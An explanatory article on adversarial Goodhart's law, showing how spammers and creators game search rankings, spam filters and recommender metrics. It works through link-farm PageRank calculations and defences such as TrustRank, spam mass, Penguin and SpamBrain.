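# Adversarial Goodhart in search rankings, spam filters and recommender systems

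## Recognising when a metric fails because someone is gaming it

Search engines score web pages, spam filters score incoming messages, and recommender systems score posts, and what people see depends on those scores. Companies can't easily measure what they want, such as the usefulness of a page, across billions of items, so they score the items on something measurable that tends to correlate with it. This works well enough until other people stand to gain from a high score. Some of them then manipulate the score itself, and it stops tracking what the company wants. This failure is called adversarial Goodhart, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

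The *operator* sets the score and acts on it. The *goal* is what the operator wants, and the *proxy*, or metric, is the measurable quantity the operator uses in its place. The *adversary* is a second agent, with a different goal, who changes behaviour because of the metric. An adversary need not be malicious or even break a rule. In web search, the goal is useful pages, the proxy might be the number of links pointing to a page, and the adversary is a site owner who wants visitors. In mail filtering, the goal is an inbox of wanted mail, the proxy is a score computed from a message's wording and sender, and the adversary is a spammer. In recommendation, the goal is satisfied viewers, the proxy is engagement (clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time), and the adversary is a creator who wants reach.

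Metrics fail for several reasons, which have different remedies. Most of these reasons don't require an adversary, so a failure alone doesn't prove that someone is gaming the metric.

### Goodhart, Campbell and four mechanisms

In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to guide policy. In a first-person account reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that each country tended to target whichever monetary aggregate (a measure of the stock of money) had so far had the most stable relationship with nominal incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some general weakening, but the breakdowns seemed worst for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. At a conference in Sydney that July, whose papers the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976, Goodhart proposed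 a law that a regularity observed in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by an authority that wants to use it for control. He meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on some limited observation and no deeper analysis.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This is catchier but looser than the original, which a newsletter essay, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, prefers with good reason. If a vaccination programme targets the number of smallpox cases, the count remains a perfectly good measure of the number of cases. Targeting a measure can, however, break its relationship with another quantity. A search engine's link counts can be accurate but no longer correlate with how useful pages are.

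The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a similar law in the same decade, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say it arguably came first. According to Campbell, the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more "corruption pressures" it comes under, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His point about damage to the process itself adds to Goodhart's law. In a school experiment in Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores lost their value as information, and the teaching got worse. The web analogue would be a search engine that counts links and so encourages people to fill the web with links no reader has reason to follow.

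Neither law separates the ways in which a proxy can fail. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did so in December 2017 in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*, with basketball for most of the examples:

- Regressional Goodhart: choosing by an imperfect proxy also chooses for the proxy's error, so a random seven-footer will probably play worse than the best player of the day, who stood six foot three.
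- Causal Goodhart: pushing up a proxy that merely correlates with the goal can leave the goal where it was, as when someone takes up basketball in order to grow taller.
- Extremal Goodhart: very high values of the proxy turn up in circumstances unlike those in which it worked, and Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent bends the proxy to its own purposes, as when aspiring professionals lie about their height.

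Adversarial Goodhart involves the operator's goal V, the proxy U and the adversary's goal W. The operator notices that high U goes with high V and starts choosing items with high U. The adversary learns of this. Because V and W draw on the same limited resources (a results page has only one top place), the adversary can't rely on the operator's choices to serve W by luck, but it can make high U coincide with high W. The more it succeeds, the less room remains at the top of the ranking for items with high V, and the correlation between U and V disappears. Garrabrant knew of few remedies, and the main one was to keep the proxy secret.

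Garrabrant also takes this to be the main mechanism behind Goodhart's original law. Goodhart's recollections mostly support that view, since he stresses that the people being controlled acquire a reason to adjust their behaviour to the target. But he adds that authorities like to show that they met the targets they set, and may change their own conduct or ignore manipulation so that they can claim success. So the pressure on a metric can also come from inside the operator's organisation.

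### How another agent's goal gets into the score

Manheim and Garrabrant put the adversarial case into two short equations. They write of a regulator where this section has an operator:

operator's metric = operator's goal + X

agent's metric = agent's goal × X

X is anything that raises the operator's metric but isn't part of the operator's goal. The agent sees which metric the operator has chosen, then picks items that score high on both X and the agent's own goal.

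Suppose a publisher has two draft pages, each of which would earn 4 if people visited it. The honest page has a usefulness of 6 and an X of 1, so the search engine would score it 7. The padded page has a usefulness of only 3, but bought links raise its X to 5, so it would score 8. The publisher's rule values the honest page at 4 × 1 = 4 and the padded one at 4 × 5 = 20, so the publisher puts up the padded page. That page is the better choice by both the publisher's metric and the search engine's, but it is half as useful to the reader.

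The multiplication captures an effect that a sum would miss. Suppose X averages zero over all possible pages and is unrelated to what the pages earn. (Manheim and Garrabrant allow any normal distribution here, but the claim needs a mean of zero.) Then the agent's metric is uncorrelated with the agent's goal, so picking pages by it wouldn't help the agent make money. But if the operator discards every page below some score, the remaining pages have mostly positive X, and among them the product rises with the agent's earnings. Picking pages by the agent's metric therefore becomes useful only because the operator selects by score. A first clue that someone is gaming a metric is effort that would make no sense if the metric didn't exist, such as buying links from sites that have no readers.

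In this model, the agent had its own aims before the operator arrived, and the operator either didn't know about them or wasn't wary enough of them. Manheim and Garrabrant call this *adversarial misalignment*. They distinguish it from *cobra effects*, in which the operator creates the incentive, usually by paying for the metric, so that the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the operator's metric. In a normal cobra effect, the agent then raises the metric through another cause that was constant or unobserved when the operator designed the scheme. In a non-causal cobra effect, the agent only selects hard on the metric, which worsens the regressional or extremal errors already in it.

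The name comes from a story about British India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them. The breeding almost certainly never happened. The archival search behind Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. The society traced the rumour to an 1873 newspaper item whose writer doubted it, and found that naturalists whom the Bombay government consulted in 1887 thought such breeding "highly improbable". In a sounder example, from Hanoi in 1902, the French colonial government paid one cent for each rat's tail, and rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

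The distinction affects what an operator can change. A platform that pays creators by the view has set up a cobra-type incentive and can change the payment terms. A mail provider does not pay spammers, who wanted to reach inboxes before the filter existed, so it can only change the filter. Web search is closer to the spam case, although a search engine that also sells the advertising on the pages it ranks helps create the incentive.

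### Best response to a pass mark

The standard tool for predicting how much gaming to expect is strategic classification, the study of decision rules whose subjects can change their features, with some effort or expense, in order to be accepted. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) opens with an example from school admissions. The number of books in a household correlates strongly with a child's success at school, but books are cheap, so if a school selected pupils by that number, parents could fill an attic with unread books. The paper uses the word *gaming* only for moves that are neither dishonest nor against the rules. That definition is too narrow to cover spam and bought links, so here gaming means raising one's score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, whether or not the rules allow it.

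They model the situation as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, a rule that accepts or rejects. The Contestant, who starts with features x, may change them to y at a cost c(x, y), and makes the change that brings the most after costs. This is the *best response*:

Δ(x) = the y that maximises f(y) − c(x, y)

The Jury sets its rule before people respond to it, so it should choose the rule that will best classify them by their original features after everyone has responded. A decade later, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still defines the problem this way.

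A small example shows the formula at work. Suppose quality runs evenly from 0 to 10 among the entrants to some platform, and the operator wants those of quality 7 or more. Without gaming, the score equals quality and the pass mark is 7. Acceptance is worth 1 to an entrant and each faked point costs 0.5, so it pays to fake up to two points and no more. Everyone from 5 upwards now passes. (Somebody at exactly 5 gains nothing either way. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, let such a person through, Hardt and colleagues would have them stay put, and with an even spread it makes no difference.)

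| Pass mark | Who passes, by true quality | Share of entrants | Average true quality of those accepted | Who fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, no gaming | 7 to 10 | 30% | 8.5 | nobody |
| 7 | 5 to 10 | 50% | 7.5 | those from 5 to 7 |
| 8 | 6 to 10 | 40% | 8.0 | those from 6 to 8 |
| 9 | 7 to 10 | 30% | 8.5 | those from 7 to 9 |

With a pass mark of 7, gaming lowers the average quality of accepted entrants from 8.5 to 7.5. The operator's records would look fine because every accepted entrant has a score of at least 7, but an unusually large share, two in five, have a score of exactly 7.

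Raising the mark to 9 restores the original set of people who pass, because only those within two points of 9 find faking worthwhile. But the good entrants between 7 and 9, who used to pass without faking, must now fake too, which on average uses up half of what acceptance is worth to them.

The repair also depends on knowing what faking costs, and on that cost being the same for everyone. Suppose half the entrants can fake points at 0.25 each, so they can afford four. A mark of 9 now admits anyone in that half with a quality of at least 5. A mark of 11, if faked scores can go that high, would raise their minimum quality to 7 but exclude everyone in the other half with a quality below 9. No single mark gets both groups right. In practice the cost of faking surely varies, since an established link-seller can produce a link for far less than a village bakery can.

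A pass mark suits a filter that either delivers or blocks, but a ranking rewards every extra point, so the agent's best response is different. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) studies a published formula that adds up weighted features. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 in the score and faking *a* units of it costs the agent 2*a*². The agent's net gain, 2*a* − 2*a*², is largest at half a unit, which raises the score by 1 at a cost of 0.5. In general, agents fake a feature most when it has a large weight and a low cost.

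If all agents face the same cost of faking, every score rises by 1, and the operator can subtract 1 from each to make predictions as accurate as before. Agents keep faking because anyone who stopped would fall a point below their true score. Hennessy and Goodhart describe an economy stuck in manipulation that benefits nobody. An operator who watched only the score's accuracy would not see the waste. Hennessy and Goodhart also cite work by Frankel and Kartik in which differences between agents prevent the operator from eliminating the bias, much as the two different costs of faking did in the pass mark example.

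Such models assume that people play exact best responses, which Milli and colleagues themselves think is unlikely. Finding the Jury's best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues give efficient, near-optimal methods for simple costs, where each state has its own price (as a hundred books do), but prove that for general costs even a close approximation is NP-hard, and so impractical for large problems. They also tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that they assumed to be only roughly right. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. The models are therefore probably best taken as a guide to direction. For example, Milli and colleagues note that the number of likes on a page may predict its quality well but is easy to inflate, so a ranking that expects gaming should give it little weight.

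### Gaming and real improvement

Effort spent on raising a score often changes quality too, although everything so far has assumed that it doesn't. *Maximizing Welfare with Incentive-Aware Evaluation Mechanisms* (2020) uses the example of a university that relies heavily on the SAT, the American admissions test. Applicants can raise their scores by understanding the material better, by taking preparation lessons, or by cheating. Understanding the material better also makes them better candidates. According to the paper, the models of Hardt and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues leave this possibility out. In those models, changing one's features never changes one's underlying quality and can only hurt the operator.

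The pass-mark example changes if the 0.5 raises an entrant's real quality by a point. With the mark at 7, everyone between 5 and 7 improves to 7. Half the entrants pass and the operator sees the same scores as before, but no accepted entrant is now below 7, their average quality is 7.9 instead of 7.5, and the average quality of all entrants rises by 0.2 points. An operator who mistook this for gaming and raised the mark to 9 would be working against the improvement that the metric should encourage.

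Scores alone cannot show whether there has been a real improvement or only a rise in the score, because they are identical in both cases. Someone has to check the goal separately, by reading the pages or asking the viewers. The intention of the person being scored does not settle the question either. A site owner who makes a slow page load faster purely to climb the rankings has improved the page, while one who repeats a keyword forty times in the sincere belief that it helps readers has not. Test preparation lessons are harder to classify because they teach both understanding and test technique, and much of what website owners do to rank higher in search results is similarly mixed.

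### A test for diagnosis

When a metric stops tracking its goal, an operator can usually tell whether gaming is the cause by asking whether the failure would remain if nobody knew the metric or gained from it. Only an adversarial failure would go away. Regressional and extremal failures would remain because they come from the operator's own selection, and causal failures would remain because they come from the operator's own intervention.

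Suppose a platform ranks videos by watch time and finds that its top videos leave viewers dissatisfied. One possible cause is that people fall asleep with autoplay on, which would happen just as often if no creator had ever heard of watch time. Another is that creators have learned to stretch a four-minute recipe to eleven minutes, which depends on their knowing about the metric. A spam filter's error rate can also rise with or without gaming. If the filter misclassifies a type of newsletter that was missing from its training data, the newsletter's publishers may not know the filter exists. But if the errors cluster on messages whose senders keep changing the wording until one gets through, those senders clearly know about the filter.

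Creators who know nothing about the ranking formula can still copy whatever did well last week. If padded videos did well, more of them will appear next week. Manheim and Garrabrant mention this kind of evolutionary selection, where each generation starts from the survivors of the one before. Creators' ignorance of the metric doesn't protect it in such cases, because the benefit of ranking well is enough to drive the copying.

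An operator can look for gaming by comparing, for instance, scores from before and after the metric began to count, or items whose owners have something at stake with items whose owners don't. Campbell made a similar comparison between voting statistics and the census in Chicago. Voting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people in the region distrusted the voting statistics and widely trusted the census. Campbell's explanation was that votes had always had consequences for jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. He conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal.

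Neither a vanishing correlation between metric and goal at the top of a ranking nor outright bad top results are enough to show that someone is gaming the metric, because both can occur without an adversary. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) model what happens to a goal under increasingly strict selection on a proxy that equals the goal plus a discrepancy, with no adversary involved. If both parts follow a normal distribution and the goal varies more than the discrepancy, the correlation between proxy and goal falls towards zero among the top scorers, but the goal itself keeps rising. They call this outcome benign. If the discrepancy is prone to extreme values, and large discrepancies go with low quality, stricter selection pushes the goal towards its minimum.

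A metric can fail partly because of gaming and partly for other reasons. Garrabrant observes that an adversary can more easily manipulate a few cases with extreme proxy values than all cases at once, so gaming will tend to concentrate where the metric was already least reliable. In these mixed cases, part of the failure would remain even without the gaming, and the operator has two repairs to make.

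### Whether "adversarial" is too broad

The test groups together spammers, parents with attics full of books, creators on a payment scheme, and officials who manipulate their own figures. A follow-up post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, objects to this breadth. Its author had at first thought the category too broad to be of much use, and had also disliked that it is defined in terms of agents while the other categories are defined in terms of statistics. The author later withdrew part of this objection, accepting "adversarial" as a good category but one that is still far broader than the others and needs dividing.

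The post, which calls its own suggestions half-baked, describes an operator who delegates a task to an agent and gets the incentives wrong. The incentives may reward the wrong outcome most. They may reward the right outcome most but discourage progress at some point on the way to it, as with a tax that jumps from 10% to 15% of all income at some threshold, so that people just below it have reason not to earn more. Or the agent may have enough influence over the reporting that deceiving the operator is easier than doing the job.

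Manheim replied that he agreed the adversarial category was the least clear of the four. He argued that every failure involving several agents is one of the single-agent failures, caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. If he is right, "adversarial" names a reason the other three failures happen rather than a fourth way for a proxy to break. The padded web page fits this view well. The publisher set the metric directly without changing the page's usefulness, which is causal Goodhart carried out by someone other than the metric's user.

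There is still a good case for keeping the category, because it affects what the operator should do next. When the error is purely regressional, Garrabrant advises still choosing the item with the highest proxy value, which remains the best bet even though it will turn out somewhat worse than its proxy value suggests. When there is an adversary, the same policy rewards whoever manipulates the proxy best. An adversary also responds to the operator's corrections, whereas statistical error does not. In the pass-mark example, entrants faked more when the mark was raised, and the operator had to predict this to choose 9 sensibly.

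The proposed subdivisions all assume that one party has delegated a task to another. This is true of a platform and the creators it pays, and the three kinds of mistake would make a reasonable checklist for anyone designing a payment scheme. The subdivisions don't fit spam filtering, because a mail provider never asked the spammer to do anything.

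## Working out what a link farm gains from PageRank, and raising its cost

Web search is a good setting for quantifying gaming because its best-known proxy, PageRank, has a published formula. PageRank, which Google's founders devised in the late 1990s, rates a page by the number and scores of the pages that link to it. Anyone with the formula can work out how much one more page or link adds to a score. A spammer's best response depends on how that gain compares with the cost of getting the page or link. Most defences raise that cost rather than make gaming impossible.

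### The surfer and the equation

*The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) described a prototype called Google that covered 24 million web pages. Automated search engines at the time relied on matching keywords, often with poor results. In November 1997, only one of the four leading commercial engines listed itself in the top ten results for its own name. Brin and Page proposed to treat a link like an academic citation, as a sign that somebody thought the linked page was worth visiting.

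Picture a surfer who clicks on links at random forever. At each page the surfer follows one of the links with probability c, or gets bored with probability 1 − c and jumps to a page drawn at random from the whole web. Brin and Page usually set c, the damping factor, to 0.85. A page's PageRank is the share of time the surfer spends on it:

p(A) = (1 − c)/N + c × [p(T₁)/L(T₁) + … + p(Tₙ)/L(Tₙ)]

N is the number of pages on the web, T₁ to Tₙ are the pages that link to A, and L(T) is the number of links on page T. The first term covers arrivals by random jump, which are equally likely for every page, and the second covers arrivals by link. A page with a score of 20/N and four links passes 0.85 × 5/N, or 4.25/N, to each page it links to. Every score depends on other scores, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the values settle. (The equation that Brin and Page printed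 leaves out the division by N. Its scores therefore average 1 instead of adding up to 1, as they say the scores do, but the pages come out in the same order.)

The average page scores 1/N if every page has at least one outgoing link. A page with no incoming links scores 0.15/N, all of it from random jumps.

Links tracked quality at first because people linked to pages they thought deserved a mention and had no reason to think about the score. Brin and Page give the example of Yahoo's home page, then a hand-made directory, which was unlikely to link to broken or low-quality pages. They report that PageRank matched people's idea of importance well, although their evidence was mostly their experience with the prototype and a few sample queries.

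They wrote that companies manipulating search engines for profit had become "a serious problem", and that page descriptions hidden from readers had largely failed as a ranking signal because people abused them. They designed their ranking so that no single factor could have too much influence and repeating a word stopped helping after a certain count. They also thought that sending the bored surfer only to a chosen page or group of pages could make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), a companion paper, expressed even more confidence in this personalised form of the score. It said that, at worst, people could buy links on important sites, which seemed under control because it cost money.

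The argument from cost holds only if a page's owner has to persuade other people to link to it. A spammer can instead create the linking pages, which costs very little.

### What a thousand pages buy

*Link Spam Alliances* (Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina, 2005) calculates how much a link farm can raise a page's PageRank. In the model, a spammer controls k *boosting* pages, which exist only to raise the ranking of one *target* page. The spammer's time and the fees for domains and hosting limit k. The spammer may also get links from pages that other people run, for instance by posting on an unmoderated bulletin board. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina call these hijacked links, and call the PageRank they bring *leakage*, written λ. They published the analysis because, in their experience, spammers already used all of these techniques widely.

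In a link farm with 1,000 boosting pages, no outside links and a damping factor of 0.85, each boosting page scores 0.15/N if no page links to it. It passes 0.85 of that, or 0.1275/N, to the target. The target receives 127.5/N from the boosting pages and has 0.15/N of its own, for a total of about 128/N.

Now let the target link back to its boosting pages. A surfer who clicks away from the target lands on a boosting page, whose only link leads back. The chance of making the round trip without getting bored is 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225. Every visit to the target therefore brings 0.7225 of a further visit, which brings 0.7225 of another, and the whole series multiplies the original score by 1/(1 − 0.7225), or 3.6. The target rises from 128/N to 460/N at no cost beyond adding some links. In general:

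p(target) = [cλ + (1 − c)(ck + 1)/N] / (1 − c²)

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina prove that no other farm of the same size does better. The target reaches its maximum if and only if the farm meets these conditions:

- every boosting page links to the target and to nothing else;
- the target links to one or more boosting pages and to nothing else;
- every hijacked link points straight at the target.

All three conditions get the surfer to the target as often as possible. A link from one boosting page to another adds a click, and the surfer has a 15% chance of getting bored at each click. A link out of the farm loses the surfer altogether. The target can link back to one boosting page or to all thousand with the same result, since the surfer returns in two clicks either way. The model doesn't allow a page to link to itself, so two clicks is the shortest return a lone target can have.

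The formula can also be used to calculate the value of outside links. Suppose the spammer gets a link onto a page with a score of 100/N that has 50 links. The leakage is 2/N, and the target gains about 6/N. A boosting page adds 0.46/N, so the hijacked link is worth about 13 boosting pages. However, the thousandth boosting page adds as much as the first, so only the cost of making pages or somebody's intervention gives the spammer a reason to stop adding them.

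### Farms that join up

Suppose two spammers each have 1,000 boosting pages. If all the boosting pages link to both targets, each target gets the average of the two original scores, which here is still 460/N. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina found a better arrangement. Each target drops the links to its own boosting pages and links only to the other target, so a surfer who reaches either one stays on the two targets until jumping to a random page. Each target's score is then the 127.65/N it started with plus 0.85 of the other's score. The two scores are equal, so p = 127.65/N + 0.85p, which gives p = 851/N.

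| Page, with 1,000 boosting pages in each farm | Its score | Combined score of that farm's boosting pages |
|---|---|---|
| A page nobody links to | 0.15/N | none |
| Target that does not link back | 128/N | 150/N |
| Target that links back | 460/N | 541/N |
| Two targets that link only to each other | 851/N | 150/N |

The alliance draws no extra PageRank from the rest of the web. Each farm of 1,001 pages has a total of 1,001/N before and after joining. When a lone target links back to its boosting pages, more than half of that total goes to those pages, which nobody wants to promote. In the alliance, the boosting pages keep only the minimum and the rest goes to the targets.

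Both partners also gain when their farms differ in size. If one farm has 1,000 boosting pages and the other 2,000, the smaller farm's target goes from 460/N to about 1,242/N and the larger one's from 919/N to about 1,310/N. The smaller partner gains twice as much because each target's gain is proportional to the size of the other farm, so the larger partner has grounds to ask for payment.

Larger alliances can work less well for some members. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina consider ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 boosting pages each. If every target links to every other target, all ten gain. By their formula, the PageRank of the smallest farm's target rises from 460/N to about 4,150/N, and that of the largest from about 4,600/N to 5,200/N. In a ring, where each target links only to the next, the largest farm's target gets about 4,320/N, less than it would have alone. Existing members also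 have reason to turn away small newcomers. Two allied farms with 20 and 10 boosting pages should admit a third only if it brings at least 16.

Sites that share a results page often have the most to gain by linking to one another, so a search engine operator can't count on competition to stop spammers from cooperating.

### Starting from pages that people have checked

A link farm depends on the PageRank its pages receive from the random jump, and restricting the jump, as Brin and Page had suggested, removes that source. *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen, 2004) turned this idea into a defence. An expert checks a small set of seed pages by hand, and PageRank is then calculated with the random jump going only to seeds that passed. Trust spreads from these seeds along links, losing 15% at each step and dividing among the links on a page. The method relies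 on good pages seldom linking to bad ones.

With this change, boosting pages no longer receive random jumps, so they have nothing to pass on. A target with no link from the trusted part of the web scores zero, however many boosting pages it has. The farm formula reduces to the leakage term, cλ/(1 − c²), where λ now stands for trust that leaks in.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on the AltaVista search engine's index from August 2003, with pages grouped into 31 million sites. To find seeds from which trust would spread widely, they ran PageRank with all links reversed, which favours sites that lead to many others. They took the top 25,000, kept the 7,900 or so that appeared in a major web directory, examined 1,250 by hand and accepted 178. Each accepted site was run by an identifiable organisation, such as a university, company or government agency.

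To evaluate TrustRank, they sorted the 31 million sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score, and drew 50 sites from each. Of these 1,000 sites, 748 were usable, of which 613 were good and 135 were spam. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the usable sites in the second-highest bucket were spam, and the share reached 50% in the ninth and tenth. When they ranked the sites by TrustRank instead, the top five buckets contained virtually no spam. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell by seven buckets on average, while good sites mostly stayed where they were.

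These percentages are rough because the sample had at most 50 sites from each PageRank bucket and one of the three researchers judged them all. They say they could not find an expert at a search company with time for weeks of checking. TrustRank was also much better at keeping spam out of the top of a ranking than it would have been as a filter. If an operator had kept only the top ten TrustRank buckets, 86% of the remaining sample sites would have been good, compared with 82% of the whole sample, and the operator would have lost 45% of the good sites.

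Spammers can respond to TrustRank by getting links from trusted pages. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe messages posted on respectable boards, and *honey pots*, which are pages that offer something useful, such as copies of Unix manuals, but also contain hidden links to spam. Some spammers had copied the whole of the Open Directory, a large volunteer-edited list of websites, and those copies crowded the top of the list of seed candidates until the researchers filtered them out. Farm structure also still helps. A lone target that links back to its farm multiplies incoming trust by about 3.1, and two allied targets with equal leakage multiply it by about 5.7. But under TrustRank worthless pages no longer help, so spammers need links from sites with something to lose, which are harder to get.

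TrustRank puts some honest sites at a disadvantage. More than 13 million of the 31 million sites had no incoming links, so TrustRank gave them all zero and could not tell good from bad among them. This did little immediate harm, because PageRank already put them at the bottom, but it makes it no easier for a new site to climb. In *Topical TrustRank*, Wu, Goel and Davison add that the seeds may not cover all the web's topics and that the method favours larger communities. They propose splitting the seeds by topic, computing trust separately for each topic and combining the scores. The seeds probably leave gaps in language too, because a judge can't easily choose sites they can't read. In the original evaluation, the judge had to set aside 43 sites, mainly East Asian ones, partly because they had no English translation.

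### Measuring how much of a score is boosting

TrustRank finds pages to favour. *Spam mass*, which Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina describe with the farm model, finds pages to suspect. It compares a page's ordinary PageRank, p, with the score p̃ that the page gets when the random jump reaches only known non-spam pages:

relative spam mass = (p − p̃)/p

For the isolated farm with a thousand boosting pages, p̃ is zero and the relative mass is 100%. A page whose score comes from known good pages has a relative mass near zero. The method picked out 25,000 sites in the same AltaVista index, and about 95% of them were targets of very large link farms.

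That is a much lower rate of false accusation than TrustRank would give as a filter, but the task is narrower. Fewer than one site in a thousand came under suspicion, and the figure does not measure how many smaller farms escaped detection. Five per cent of 25,000 is still about 1,250 sites, some of which may have been innocent.

A spammer can lower the mass by mixing in outside links. To bring the thousand-page farm down to 50%, the target would need as much score from known good pages as from boosting. That takes leakage of about 150/N, or 75 links like the one in the earlier example. The target would then score 920/N, double its earlier score, so a spammer who can easily get such links has good reason to do so. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina concede that spam mass misses targets that get most of their score from good pages.

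Two other methods detect link farms by their structure. Fetterly and colleagues looked for unusually large groups of pages with exactly the same number of links in or out. The vast majority belonged to spam farms, which programs often generate from a pattern. Zhang and colleagues looked for groups of pages that multiply the PageRank they receive from outside by close to 1/(1 − c), or 6.7, as the allied targets do. Bloggers who often link to one another can produce the same figure, so it justifies a closer look but doesn't prove that a group is a link farm.

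A spammer can disguise a link farm's shape with little loss. If two boosting pages link to a third, which links to the target, the farm looks less regular, and the three pages are still worth 2 × 0.85 + 1 = 2.7 ordinary boosting pages, a loss of one tenth. Spam mass is less affected by this disguise because it depends on where the score comes from and hardly at all on how the pages connect.

### Bought links: cancelling their value or punishing the buyer

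A spammer who needs links from respectable sites can pay for them. Google's rules allow paid links as advertising if the site marks them in the page's code so that they don't count towards ranking, but many buyers want links that do count. In April 2012 Google launched Penguin, an algorithm that lowered the rankings of sites whose links looked bought or manufactured. Google estimated that it noticeably affected about 3.1% of searches in English.

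Penguin at first punished sites for link spam. Google ran it only from time to time, so a site that had cleaned up its links had to wait for the next run to recover. The last wait was almost two years, ending in September 2016, when Google made Penguin a continuous part of its main ranking system. Google said Penguin would now devalue the spam instead of affecting the whole site's ranking.

Penalizing sites for bought links deters buyers at a much lower detection rate than only cancelling the links' value. Suppose a link costs 4, is worth 10 to a site if it counts, and has an even chance of being detected. If the operator only cancels the value of detected links, the link is worth 5 on average, so buying it is still profitable. The operator has to detect more than 60% of such links to make buying unprofitable. If detection also brings a penalty of 10, the expected benefit at even odds is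 zero and the buyer loses the full price on average. With that penalty, buying becomes unprofitable once the operator detects more than 30% of the links.

But a site doesn't control who links to it. Once bad links carry a penalty, a rival can buy some and point them at an innocent site, which search consultants call *negative SEO* (for search engine optimisation). The rival wants the operator to notice the links, so crude ones, which are also the cheapest, work best. If a rival can spend less than 1 to trigger a penalty of 10, the penalty creates a worse problem than the one it was meant to solve.

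This could easily happen with spam mass. A village bakery's page might score 20/N, all of it from known good pages, so that its spam mass is zero. If a competitor points a thousand boosting pages at it, its score rises by 127.5/N and its spam mass rises to 86%. An operator who demoted every page above 80% would punish the bakery for something it did not do and may not know about. If the operator instead subtracted only the boosted part, the bakery's score would return to 20/N and the competitor would have wasted the money.

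In October 2012, six months after Penguin's launch, Google released a disavow tool, which lets site owners ask it to ignore particular links to their sites. Google advises most site owners not to use it, because its systems can usually tell which links to trust. It is hard for outsiders to judge how often planted links have done real damage, because only Google can see how its systems treated the links, and a site owner caught buying links has a reason to blame a rival.

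Cancelling a link's value is safer for innocent sites, but it needs better detection to deter anyone. It also leaves the buyer free to try again with links that look more natural, such as a link in a passable article on a real site.

### Learned detection

Such links are hard to distinguish from honest ones with a fixed rule. Google now uses SpamBrain, which *Explaining SpamBrain* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a machine-learning system that checks pages, sites and links against Google's published spam policies. When it finds a breach, it demotes the content, removes it from results, or cancels any value a manipulative link was passing. In December 2022 Google used it for an update aimed specifically at links, covering both sites that bought them and sites that existed to pass them on.

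The main change for spammers is that nobody outside Google can calculate what one more link will bring, as they can with plain PageRank. When a bought link does nothing, the buyer can't tell whether SpamBrain cancelled it or it was weak to begin with. Spammers can still watch the rankings and copy whatever survives. A system trained on past spam is also likely to be weakest on methods that were rare in its training data, so spammers will probably shift towards those.

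SpamBrain may well be much better than its predecessors, but outsiders have little evidence for judging this. No test comparable to the AltaVista ones, with a sample and an error rate, seems to be public. Google's published policies list what it forbids, which gives honest site owners some protection, but they don't show how often SpamBrain makes mistakes.

### PageRank today

Google still uses PageRank, though not in its 1998 form. Its public guide to its ranking systems lists PageRank among the core ones and says that how it works has evolved a lot since the launch. Court records from the US government's search monopoly case include notes of a February 2025 call with a Google engineer, HJ Kim. The notes describe PageRank as a single signal about a page's distance from a known good source, which feeds into a broader quality score.

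Distance from a known good source is much closer to TrustRank than to the original random surfer. If the description is accurate, an isolated farm should gain little or nothing from its boosting pages, however many it has. The figures of 460/N and 851/N would then apply to the published formula and not to Google's current rankings. Links from sites near the trusted sources would still be worth buying, but the notes don't give the signal's weight, so people outside Google, including link sellers, can only guess how much such a link is worth.

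### The spam updates of 2026

Google's detection systems run all the time, and now and then it releases a noticeable improvement, which it calls a spam update. A consultant's blog post, GSQi's *Google’s August 2026 Spam Update* (2026), compares these updates to patches for spam that is slipping past the main ranking system. By early December there had been five in 2026, all of them worldwide and in every language:

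| Update | Began | Finished | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 24 March | 25 March | about 19.5 hours |
| June | 24 June | 26 June | about 2 days |
| August | 18 August | 21 August | 2 days 16 hours |
| September | 24 September | 8 October | 13 days 16 hours |
| December | 8 December | 9 December | about 28 hours |

The August times come from Google's log entry for the *August 2026 spam update* (2026), and the other dates up to October come from Rijo (2026), *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*. The March rollout was the fastest on record. Google called the September update normal and did not explain its length, even though a Google employee had shown figures at an October talk in which spam updates took one or two days. Schwartz (2026), in *Google December 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, reported that the December update finished in little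 more than a day.

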